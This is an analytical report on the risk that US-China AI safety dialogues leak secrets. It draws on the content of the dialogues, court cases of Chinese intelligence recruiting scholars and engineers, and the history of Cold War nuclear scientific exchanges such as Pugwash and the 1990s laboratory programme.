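The latest statement, from London in April 2026, is the most technical. Its full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement recommends filtering dangerous biological information out of training data, using automatic classifiers to spot misuse, and rewriting old software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. It also says that leading AI systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, a claim that sounds much like Anthropic's public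 statements about Mythos.

An engineer at an AI company would almost certainly know all of these methods already. The London statement tells developers to filter their data but doesn't say which filter works or how much it reduces performance, the details a competitor would want. Scientists have published more technical material elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), for instance, has sections on assessing the risk of losing control of AI and on building secure facilities for testing it.

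Much less is known about the closed sessions. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* says that in Beijing the scientists "shared research agendas in AI safety". A research agenda may already be on a laboratory's website, or it may reveal which unpublished results made a line of work look promising. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and they held similar meetings after the Shanghai talks. Anything a scientist said on the first day in Beijing could therefore have come up again in front of those officials and executives.

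Contact also continues between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, held a safety seminar at Tsinghua a month before the London meeting.

### Chips, rare earths and a television summary

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations publishes an unusually detailed account of its digital economy dialogue. In October 2025 the American delegates acknowledged that China's controls on rare earths were affecting the US chip and defence industries, and the Chinese delegates acknowledged that China could lose market share because of them. Both points were already well known. Otherwise the admissions might have mattered, because Trump and Xi were meeting in South Korea on the dialogue's last day, partly to settle such disputes.

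The text also says that progress in advanced computing now depends less on process nodes (roughly, how small a chip's circuits are) than on heat, energy, cooling and materials. It doesn't record who made this point. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the national semiconductor association and the dean of Peking University's chip school, who might well know something unpublished about this. But Chinese delegates also had a motive to say that small circuits matter less than they used to, because American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips.

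Other series publish only an agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and think tanks were due to discuss cooperation on AI with the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing in August 2026. Its source is Chinese state television, and it doesn't report what anyone said about AI.

### The known content, sorted

| Type of content | Known example | Already public? |
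|---|---|---|
| Policy positions | Definitions of military AI terms | Yes, in both governments' documents |
| Policy positions | Human control over nuclear launch | Yes on the American side, from 2022; Xi publicly endorsed it in 2024 |
| Policy positions | American ideas for resuming military talks | No, but the US government floated them on purpose |
| Policy positions | Effects of rare-earth controls on both economies | Yes, in general terms |
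| Risk scenarios | War games about AI accidents and escalation | No, participants wrote them for the meetings, though the dangers were familiar |
| Risk scenarios | Draft rules for investigating weapons accidents | No, participants were still working on them in 2024 |
| Published research | Safeguards and AI abilities in the London statement | Apparently all of it |
| Uncertain | Early Brookings-Tsinghua memos on how AI fails | Unknown, because the memos don't appear to be public |
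| Uncertain | Research agendas that scientists shared in Beijing | Unknown |
| Unpublished technical detail | No confirmed example | Not applicable |

The two uncertain rows matter most for the argument about leaks, and both could be harmless. The participants or their governments meant to share the remaining unpublished items with the other side.

### Who could contradict the participants

No transcript of a closed session appears to be public, and no outside body seems to have studied what participants gave away. Outsiders can check the glossary against government documents and confirm that the two presidents endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. Beran is a useful witness to the deliberate messages because she was in government when it sent them, but she is also the incoming president of the National Committee, which runs its own dialogues.

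Journalists have added a little. DefenseScoop talked to two participants before the Thailand meeting and, at their request, held the story until the meeting ended. The New York Times report on the Singapore meeting is the closest to an independent account, since it included the worries of US officials who had no obvious reason to make the dialogue look good. It also described a refused request, which the organisers probably would not have announced.

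Participants who vouch for the dialogues may be honest and still miss a leak. Someone who let something slip at dinner may not have noticed, and would have good reason to keep quiet if they had. Meserole counted side conversations and dinners among the main ways the Brookings-Tsinghua teams built trust, and none of that talk appears in the published work. The lack of a reported leak is therefore only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

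If the former official is right that someone at every meeting collects information, Chinese intelligence may have a better record of these conversations than the organisers do.

### Generals and engineers

Xu and Sun (2024) write in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals. They may know war plans, intelligence sources or how weapons perform, but they have a legal duty to protect classified information and long practice in discussing their work without revealing it. Some of what they know also goes out of date. Shanahan left the Pentagon in 2020, so his knowledge of particular military AI projects is several years old, though he probably still understands well how the Pentagon makes decisions.

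A developer's staff know things like what the next model can do, which training methods failed and how the company guards its model weights, and much of this knowledge is current. Their employment contracts usually forbid them to reveal it, but most of them have probably never had to deal with a foreign intelligence service. If someone asks how an unreleased model behaved in testing, a general can truthfully say "I don't know," but an engineer who does know has to refuse to answer in a group of scientists who are used to answering each other's questions.

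The two groups already overlap. Meserole was running the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, when he spoke at the 2025 webinar. He said he had taken part in the dialogue's 11 rounds. The CISS podcast with the Alibaba researcher also discussed how industry can bring first-hand experience to the talks.

The overlap is greater at IDAIS. According to IDAIS, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. A signature doesn't prove that someone attended every session, but these lists suggest that the meetings brought together people who could reveal valuable know-how and people who could use it.

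Several participants want more meetings between technical experts. Xu and Sun would like scientists and companies to move the talks towards technical problem-solving, including safety benchmarks and testing protocols. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations delegations recommended that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control. Xiao proposes a technical working group that would meet regularly and exchange experience as new models appear. These proposals would bring the people with the most current technical secrets into discussions of testing, where they could most easily reveal those secrets by accident.

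Engineers would also improve the discussion, because former officials can't explain why a safety test failed. A dialogue without engineers may leak less partly because the participants have less technical knowledge to share. Xiao says that companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the newest knowledge about AI risks, while governments have the authority to act.

Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to know that taking part in a dialogue won't make future travel or exchanges harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. Meeting online avoids the risks of hotel stays and dinners, but anyone on the call can record it.

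Convenors can also choose technical experts who don't know any one company's secrets. IDAIS already relies heavily on professors such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who can judge whether a testing method makes sense. Some professors also advise AI companies, so a convenor would need to ask about that before inviting them.

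## Espionage cases that began with an academic invitation or think-tank contact

Prosecutors in the United States, Estonia and Germany have brought espionage cases that began with a lecture invitation, an approach after a talk, or contact from a stranger who claimed to work for a think tank. Enough is public about five of these cases to follow them more or less from start to finish. None of the five began at an AI safety dialogue, but they show how Chinese intelligence officers can use a scholarly setting. Most of the known harm came in private, after the formal event.

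### A lecture in Nanjing

David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, specialised in composite fan blades for jet engines. In March 2017 Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international exchange office at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, contacted him on LinkedIn and invited him to lecture there. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Xu* (2024), the university would pay for the trip, and Chen hoped to hear about composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng, who was already going to China to see family, accepted. He told Chen that an agreement with GE barred him from discussing his work there or sharing the company's proprietary information. He didn't tell GE about the invitation.

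Before leaving, Zheng copied five export-controlled GE training files onto his personal computer without permission. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui", supposedly a director of a provincial science association. "Qu Hui" was in fact Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security whose job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. After the lecture, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for the talk and his travel, and Xu told him he was welcome to come back and give more talks.

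The FBI investigated the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. On the FBI's instructions, he offered Xu another exchange, then said GE was sending him to Europe instead. Xu told him the files he had provided contained "pretty good stuff" and asked him to bring his work computer and to copy the files onto a separate drive as well. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes, and investigators recovered a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

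A jury convicted Xu on all four counts. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the sentence in July 2024, and the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024) reports that the court rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion that August.

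The two counts specific to GE were for attempts. Zheng was working for the FBI by the time he arranged to meet Xu in Europe, so their messages are much better evidence of what Xu wanted than of what GE lost. The trial judge put the intended loss at about $50 million, assuming that a competing engine would take 1 per cent of the business for one year.

Zheng was one of many guests. From 2013 Xu and his colleagues invited aviation experts from several foreign companies, generally choosing people with connections to China. Before each visit Xu met Chinese specialists from the university or from state-owned aviation companies and told them which technology he wanted. After meeting the visitor, the specialists assessed what they had obtained and worked out whether to ask for more. This is probably the most worrying detail for a dialogue convenor, because a visitor to such an event can't tell whether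 a real professor's question came from an intelligence officer.

### Approaches after a talk

In 2015, Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student known as Dickson Yeo, gave a presentation in Beijing on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo agreed were true, says he came to understand that at least four of them worked for Chinese intelligence. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese military. He refused but kept working for these contacts.

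Yeo's contacts wanted what they called "scuttlebutt", meaning non-public information, first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. At one meeting in a hotel room in China, an operative asked him for such information on the US Department of Commerce, the trade war and artificial intelligence. More than once, all his contacts gave him the same assignment. He concluded that one office in Beijing was sending questions to several branches, in which case the branches were probably asking other people like him too.

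Yeo soon became a recruiter himself. In 2018, as instructed, he set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs. More than 400 people sent CVs, and by his account 90 per cent of them were American military or government staff with security clearances. He then lived in Washington for about six months in 2019 and went to think-tank events to find people who would write papers for him. He paid a State Department employee who was unhappy at work $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving cabinet member. He paid an army officer at the Pentagon, who had told him about the trauma of serving in Afghanistan, at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal would affect China. Yeo told these people that the reports were for clients in Asia.

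In November 2019 he flew back to the United States, planning to ask the army officer for classified material, but law enforcement officers stopped and arrested him at the airport before he could. The agreed facts don't include how they had identified him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, he pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power without notifying the Attorney General, an offence that doesn't require passing secrets.

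The German case also began on a lecture trip. Prosecutors alleged that members of a Chinese intelligence service approached a political scientist, whom the German press calls Klaus L., in Shanghai in June 2010. DW's *Germany charges man with spying for China* (2021) places the lecture at Tongji University and links him to the Hanns Seidel Foundation, which is close to Bavaria's Christian Social Union. Prosecutors accused him of regularly passing on information before or after state visits and multinational conferences until November 2019, and said he received money and trips to China in return. Hong Kong Free Press' *German academic charged with spying for China* (2021) reports that he got the information mainly from his many senior political contacts.

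The case became public after police searched his home shortly before he was due to travel to Macau. German media reported that he had also worked for Germany's foreign intelligence service for about 50 years, but accounts differ on what he told it. The Business Standard's *Retired German political scientist charged with spying for China* reports that he disclosed the first Chinese approach but not the later contacts. According to the South China Morning Post's *German think tank chief's wife also charged with passing secrets to China*, his defence was that the German services knew.

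The public record of the outcome is thin. Schulze (2023), in *Chinesische Spionagetätigkeiten*, a set of questions from a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, states that a Munich court gave a former employee of the foundation a two-year suspended sentence in December 2021 for spying for China. She doesn't name the person, but the description fits Klaus L. The interior ministry's reply confirms that federal prosecutors had brought the case but doesn't mention the sentence. A conviction therefore seems very likely. (His wife also faced charges, which isn't the same as a conviction.)

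Of these people, Klaus L. most resembles a regular participant in Track II dialogues. According to the charges, he was useful because senior politicians talked to him, which is also a good reason to invite someone to a dialogue.

### Think tanks as cover

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer who had lost his security clearance when he left government in 2012 and was running a small consultancy in Virginia. In February 2017 a Chinese recruiter contacted him on a social media site, interviewed him by phone and introduced him to a supposed client, Michael Yang, who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and again in April.

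*Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017) gives the FBI's account at the time of the charges. Mallory told agents that his contacts asked him for papers on American policy and encouraged him to get a government job with access to secrets. He said they paid him $10,000 in March and $15,000 in April, and that he had given them only two short unclassified papers.

In April, customs officers at Chicago's airport found $16,500 in Mallory's hand luggage, although he had declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000. He then asked a former colleague to arrange a meeting at a government agency, where he said he believed the people in Shanghai were connected to Chinese intelligence. In May he showed FBI agents the communication device Yang had given him. He thought it deleted its messages, but some appeared on the screen while he was demonstrating the secure mode. The FBI later recovered more, including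 one in which Mallory told Yang that Yang wanted information and he himself wanted payment. The device also held three classified documents, one of them Top Secret.

A jury convicted him in June 2018. The judge then threw out the two counts of delivering and attempting to deliver defence information because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges. The convictions for conspiracy and false statements stood, and he received a 20-year sentence. Taipei Times (2019) reported that prosecutors had sought life in prison and the defence had asked for ten years.

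Green also wrote in the affidavit that the FBI had assessed since at least 2014 that the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau had a close relationship with the academy and used its employees to spot and assess possible recruits. Intelligence officers had also posed as academy staff. But the academy is a real and distinguished institution whose work Chinese policymakers read, and most of its scholars presumably do no intelligence work. The affidavit doesn't give the evidence behind the FBI's assessment, and the case against Mallory didn't depend on that assessment.

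If the FBI is right, a convenor will learn very little by looking up a Chinese counterpart's institution. Phoning the academy to ask whether somebody works there would expose an impostor, but not a real employee who also reports on visitors.

Tarmo Kõuts, an Estonian oceanographer, met officers who used a similar cover. He worked at Tallinn University of Technology, sat on the defence ministry's research council from 2006 to 2014 and had access to state secrets. He also sat on the scientific committee of a NATO undersea research centre, according to *Estonian ocean scientist convicted of spying for China*. His first contact was an Estonian woman, Gerli Mutso, whom he could trust more than a stranger online. Estonian World's *Estonian working as a recruiter for the Chinese intelligence sentenced* reports that a judge later found she had recruited him for Chinese military intelligence. ERR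 News' *Court sentences Estonian marine scientist to prison for spying for China* places the recruitment on Chinese territory in 2018.

The officers at first appeared to be employees of a Chinese think tank. The Baltic Times' *ISS* (2021) quotes Estonia's security service as saying it became clear fairly quickly who they were. They met Kõuts in several Asian countries, gave him cash, and paid for trips, expensive hotels and dinners in Michelin-starred restaurants. He was ready to talk to them about his research. The service says he hadn't disclosed any state secrets when it detained him in September 2020. The authorities haven't said publicly how they found him, and the court heard the case behind closed doors.

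Kõuts accepted a plea deal and received a three-year prison sentence in March 2021. The court confiscated about €17,000, and he was paroled a year later. An Estonian newspaper reported that he hadn't realised there was anything wrong with the original proposal, according to ERR News' *Paper*. The Baltic Times' *Estonian court hands down long prison sentence to woman* (2022) reports that a county court sentenced Mutso, who had made the introduction, to eight and a half years and found that she had received at least €21,607. She therefore earned more from Chinese intelligence than Kõuts, the scientist with the security clearance.

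### A British professor's retainer

In *Implementation*, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) describes to universities a case in which a foreign government got what it wanted without using a false identity. NPSA withholds all names, including the country's. Professor B works on advanced materials at a British university, with funding from a defence company. After six months of correspondence, a professor overseas invited B to lecture to students and young researchers.

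Several more people joined for the questions, which turned to aerospace and B's work with the defence company. On the second day the host introduced B to an official from the country's science ministry. They did not discuss the details of B's research because of a confidentiality agreement, but the official said the ministry wanted to copy the facilities B used in Britain and do similar work. B agreed to help as a consultant and accepted £5,000 as an initial retainer.

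NPSA gives the story two different endings. In the written version, the government's export control unit had heard about the lecture and contacted B, worried that some of the material might need a licence. In NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos* (2025), the professor has to meet the tax and customs authority after a voluntary disclosure. NPSA describes the videos' content as "based on real events" in British academia, but the different endings suggest that it changed some details. Neither version mentions a penalty or establishes that controlled information reached the foreign government. The story describes an approach that British officials consider realistic, but it is weaker evidence than a court judgment.

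### Where the harm came from

| Person approached | Known leak in the formal session | What followed in private | Held secrets already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng (GE Aviation) | None established | Requests for GE files and a work computer | Yes, company secrets |
| Yeo | None reported | Paid reports, then recruiting Americans | None known |
| Klaus L. | None reported | Alleged reports from political contacts over nine years | None known, but had senior contacts |
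| Mallory | No session | Classified documents | Yes, from his old job |
| Kõuts | No session | Paid meetings about his research | Yes |
| British professor | Possibly controlled material | Paid consultancy | Yes, defence research |

In most of these cases, the formal session mattered mainly as an introduction. Yeo's talk on Southeast Asian politics could have been published online without doing any damage, so a convenor who vetted its topic would have found nothing to remove. The harm to the United States came from the four years of paid work that followed, much of which Yeo did online from a list of CVs.

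Xu's operation and the British lecture are partial exceptions. In both, the visitor spoke to an audience that included people interested in protected technology, and in Xu's case an intelligence officer had briefed the specialists beforehand. A narrower topic would have helped in both cases, but it wouldn't have secured the five GE files Zheng had loaded onto his computer before he left home.

Four of the six already held secrets of some kind. Yeo and Klaus L. apparently didn't, but they were still useful to Chinese intelligence because Yeo could find people with access and Klaus L. already knew some. Dialogues attract both people who hold secrets and people who can reach them. An engineer from an AI company is in roughly Zheng's position, and a retired official who still meets ministers is closer to Klaus L.

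Track II delegates have some protection that Zheng, Yeo and Mallory lacked, because they usually arrive with a team picked by a convenor from their own country. Colleagues may notice if a delegate keeps leaving for a private hotel room. Zheng, Yeo and Mallory each dealt with their contacts without colleagues around, at the invitation of people who had chosen them. The protection ends when the delegates fly home, and most of the trouble in these cases started after the person had returned home.

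### How close any of this comes to an AI dialogue

The closest link to AI dialogues is Yeo's assignment on artificial intelligence, which came years after his talk and had nothing to do with AI safety. It isn't clear from the agreed facts what, if anything, he delivered on the subject. The request for Anthropic's Mythos model did happen at a dialogue, the Singapore meeting, but it was made openly and Anthropic refused it.

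Another of NPSA's stories does involve AI. A researcher at a British university was developing AI to detect crime in CCTV footage, with funding from a British police force, and had corresponded with a professor overseas for six months. They agreed to share data on a platform that the professor's university had built. When a newspaper alleged that the overseas university had given AI technology to its own police for watching a minority group, the British researcher tried to remove the police data, but the platform denied access. The loss came from joint research, and no conference or dialogue appears in the story.

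No known case has come from an AI dialogue, which is mildly reassuring, but such cases can take a long time to surface. The criminal complaint against Mallory came about four months after the first message, while the charges against Klaus L. came 11 years after the alleged approach. If an intelligence service had recruited someone at the first Brookings-Tsinghua round in October 2019 and the case took as long as Klaus L.'s, the charges would come around the end of 2030.

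### Why convictions don't give a rate

Xu belonged to China's civilian intelligence ministry, while Kõuts dealt with its military intelligence service, so at least two Chinese services have used scholarly cover. The practice isn't unique to China either. A retired CIA counterintelligence chief testified at Xu's trial that every intelligence service goes through the same process to recruit spies.

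The number of prosecutions isn't enough to work out how often the method succeeds, because the share of recruits who are caught is unknown. Suppose foreign experts make 10,000 scholarly visits to China, and five of those visits lead to a prosecution for spying. If the authorities catch half of all recruits, then ten visitors were recruited, or one in 1,000. If they catch one recruit in 200, then 1,000 visitors were recruited, or one in ten.

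Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of the share of these recruits who get caught, and probably nobody inside them does either. Luck clearly plays a part. A customs officer in Chicago might have waved Mallory through, and a more careful man wouldn't have handed the FBI his phone. People who avoid such mistakes are missing from the record.

These cases also leave out many people who sold nothing secret. Giving a paid opinion to a foreign client is often legal, and prosecutors have little reason to pursue a scholar who did only that. Court cases therefore probably overstate the share of people approached who held secrets. The figure of four out of six may reflect what prosecutors can charge as much as whom recruiters want.

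The record also depends on where investigators look. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined who is charged under the Act, which American prosecutors used against Xu. If the FBI watches scientists of Chinese descent more closely than others, it will find more offences among them even if they are no more likely to offend. But Xu preferred targets with connections to China, and convictions alone can't separate the effect of his preference from that of any closer FBI scrutiny.

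Relying only on Western court cases also distorts the picture. The Ministry of State Security's account of Zhang, the scientist whom a foreign consultancy courted with dinners and a contract, closely resembles Mallory's case. A reader who saw only Chinese cases would conclude that accepting Western hospitality was the danger.

Investigations far outnumber convictions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes Christopher Wray, then FBI director, as saying in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations focused on Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology. Wray said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, or some 730 a year. These figures suggest that the famous cases are a small part of what the FBI sees, but they don't show how many of those investigations involved a lecture or a think tank rather than hacking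 or theft by a company's own staff.

In 2025 prosecutors in Munich investigated whether a student from China at the city's technical university had broken confidentiality rules at an institute that researches batteries and renewable energy. By the time Rinderspacher (2025), in *Anfragen zum Plenum*, asked the Bavarian government about the outcome, the prosecutors had dropped the case for lack of evidence.

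## What exchanges between rival nuclear scientists leaked

Scientists from rival nuclear powers have met to discuss the bomb since 1957, and their governments have worried about much the same dangers that critics of AI dialogues describe. The gravest known leaks of weapons secrets didn't come from these meetings. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the first American bombs, worked on those bombs himself, more than a decade before the meetings began. An exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories did end amid accusations of spying, but the evidence about it is more mixed than its critics or defenders tend to suggest.

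### Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together for private talks on nuclear weapons. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the early meetings, the first of which was in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which looked for communist influence in American life, published a 139-page analysis of the conferences. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the analysis's 15 conclusions in a newsletter.

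The Senate staff complained that some of the founders had supported communist causes. They described the Soviet delegates as disciplined and politically experienced, and the Americans as individuals who didn't understand whom they were dealing with. They believed Moscow was using the conferences to put pressure on American nuclear policy and weaken American scientists' will to resist. They also objected to the secrecy, because Nikita Khrushchev had received the full proceedings but nobody had published them in the United States.

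The staff's 15 conclusions include no accusation that a scientist gave away a nuclear secret. The staff plainly wanted to discredit the conferences and would presumably have used such a case if they had found one. Three years later, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964) returned to Soviet influence.

Both governments had good reason to care what the delegates said. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960 and joined President Kennedy's White House staff a few weeks later, so a Soviet official who read notes of their conversations would have learned something about the next administration. There is little public documentation of how much the intelligence services on either side collected.

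Historians have mostly asked whether the Pugwash conferences changed policy. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits such contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. Zuoyue Wang, who has studied American and Chinese scientists in arms control talks, also concludes that scientists can promote such talks effectively. No well-known history describes a weapon design leaking through Pugwash. This is somewhat reassuring, but historians who weren't looking for leaks could have missed a small one.

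### Visits to the Chinese test site

American and Chinese weapons scientists began to meet in the late 1970s, as their governments restored relations. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Hecker recalls a Washington banquet in January 1979 at which Harold Agnew, then the laboratory's director, told a Chinese physicist, whom he knew as K.C. Wang, that his own main interest was defence science. Agnew didn't know that Wang, who replied that this was nice, had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

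That dinner led to an invitation, and in 1982 Agnew became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, picked up some rock cores with his hosts' permission, and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse. The surrounding rock affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the earth, and therefore how accurately a distant seismometer can measure the bomb. Five more Americans visited in 1990. Three of them had links to intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely.

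This is the best-documented technical gain from the exchange, and it went to the Americans. The Chinese hosts had allowed it, perhaps without realising how useful the rocks would be. They had become more careful by 1996, when American scientists proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, reports that the Chinese institute responsible for past nuclear tests declined because the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been.

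### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

In July 1994 the State Department asked for a formal programme. It wanted China to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, guard its nuclear materials better, and stop helping Pakistan. The American participants came from the three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

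That October, the Chinese scientists gave Hecker a list of topics they hoped to work on, including shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion, all basic science with obvious uses in a weapons laboratory. Hecker also wanted to work on basic science, partly to build trust, but Washington refused. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies approved each topic, and they limited the work to protecting and accounting for nuclear materials, monitoring a test ban, atmospheric modelling and, later, export controls.

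*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes the security arrangements. Chinese visitors stayed out of the fenced areas where classified work went on, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Counterintelligence staff checked the visitors' backgrounds, warned the Americans about elicitation before each trip and questioned them afterwards. American delegations to China travelled as a group, booked their own hotels and brought their own interpreters, and even members who spoke Chinese used English.

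The planners had noted in advance that the exchange might provide a setting for espionage and help the Chinese academy identify American experts worth targeting. They also foresaw that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme or a scientist's career.

The programme was small. At its peak it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and no money went to China. Its main achievement was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to protect a room full of nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from both countries wrote a bilingual guide.

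The Americans learned a good deal about a Chinese nuclear establishment they had barely seen before. Prindle writes that the US embassy valued a 1997 workshop on export controls as its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex. But the hosts controlled what the visitors saw. While Hecker was touring the academy's laboratories in October 1994, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

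China may have learned from the exchanges how American laboratories worked, which classification officers would not have thought to protect. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about the details of American weapons than about matters such as how the laboratories tied experiments to computer codes and attracted young talent. The academy later rebuilt itself on similar lines, with its own graduate school. Chinese scientists who had studied or worked in the United States probably taught it far more about running a laboratory than the official visits did. Hecker, who led the contacts and still defends them, doesn't count this learning as a loss.

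### What the Cox Report alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. Allegations of nuclear spying reached the committee only in its last two months. Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report* notes that the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats all approved the final text, although the Democrat John Spratt sharply criticised it on the day the public version appeared in May 1999.

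The report said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on a ballistic missile. Its chapter on these claims, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, lists espionage, reading unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories among the ways China collected information.

*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes at length a separate passage on the laboratory exchange. The passage says that senior managers of the Chinese academy visited American weapons laboratories at least twice in the mid-to-late 1990s "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It adds that visits and conferences let the Chinese meet American weapons scientists outside the official sessions, which made those scientists easier to target.

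Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who worked on the exchange, reads this as an accusation that secrets flowed out through the programme. Most of the passage claims only that the visits gave Chinese intelligence an opportunity. It gives no example of a scientist the Chinese approached or a secret a scientist revealed.

### What the evidence showed

The strongest evidence of theft was a classified Chinese document that a stranger brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained design information about the W-88, the warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles. The Cox Report says the CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the stranger, for reasons that remain unclear. American analysts still judged that the document contained real secrets.

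These secrets can't have come from the programme's workshops, which didn't begin until 1996. They could in principle have come from one of the many earlier visits, or from somewhere else entirely, since W-88 information was also spread across the Pentagon and its contractors. Nobody has publicly established the source. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom prosecutors held in solitary confinement but never charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. (Hecker, who has no sympathy for the way the government ran the case, still calls Lee's security violations egregious.)

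In April 1999 the US intelligence agencies published their own assessment, which a panel of outside experts had reviewed. The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) lists retired admiral David Jeremiah and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft among the panel's members. The agencies found that classified information China obtained by espionage had "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons, but they couldn't tell whether China had any blueprints. Arms Control Today's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* dates the start of China's collection effort to the late 1970s or earlier, long before the formal exchange.

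CBS News reported that, according to the assessment, China had also gained some valuable weapons information from public conferences and scientific exchanges. The agencies didn't publicly identify the exchanges. They attributed China's progress to several sources, including contact with American and other foreign scientists, espionage, publications, press leaks and China's own research, and said nobody could determine how much each had contributed.

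The Stanford assessment by Johnston and colleagues appeared that December. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised presidents on arms control, argued that the Cox Report never compared the supposed thefts with what was already public or with what Chinese scientists could have worked out on their own. The Cox Report also contained plain mistakes, such as saying that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb when the country had deployed three kinds.

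Panofsky's most important point was that a stolen design is of limited use to a country that can't test it. China had signed the test ban in 1996, and American designers agreed that nobody should put a new type of warhead into service untested. Even if China built something like the W-88, he thought it would change little, because the United States had thousands of warheads and China had about 20 missiles that could reach it. That part of the argument is weaker now that China has, by Hecker's estimate, perhaps 600 weapons. Hecker also says that China's tests in the 1990s proved the principles of smaller, more advanced warheads.

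According to the Stanford chapter on the exchange, the discussions never "came close" to information that could help China's weapons programme. Di Capua also wrote that chapter, so this is an insider's judgement, though a well-informed one. The security rules he describes make a leak in the official sessions unlikely. They are weaker evidence about what people said at dinner, where, according to the Cox Report, the danger lay.

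| Claim | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| China had classified information about the W-88 | Accepted by US intelligence, but the source is unknown |
| Espionage sped up China's weapons programme | Judged probable by US intelligence, by an unknown amount |
| China learned useful things at conferences and exchanges | Also judged true by US intelligence, without public examples |
| The 1990s laboratory exchange leaked weapon designs | No public evidence |
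| Chinese visitors used the exchange to pick out targets | Plausible, and the planners expected it, but no public example |

### How the exchange ended

China stopped the exchange. In February 1999, as the allegations spread, a Chinese institute told the Americans that joint work on test-ban monitoring would have to wait for a better time. China's senior arms control official then cancelled a visit to Sandia because his presence there would inflame passions further. Congress and US government agencies also strongly discouraged contact.

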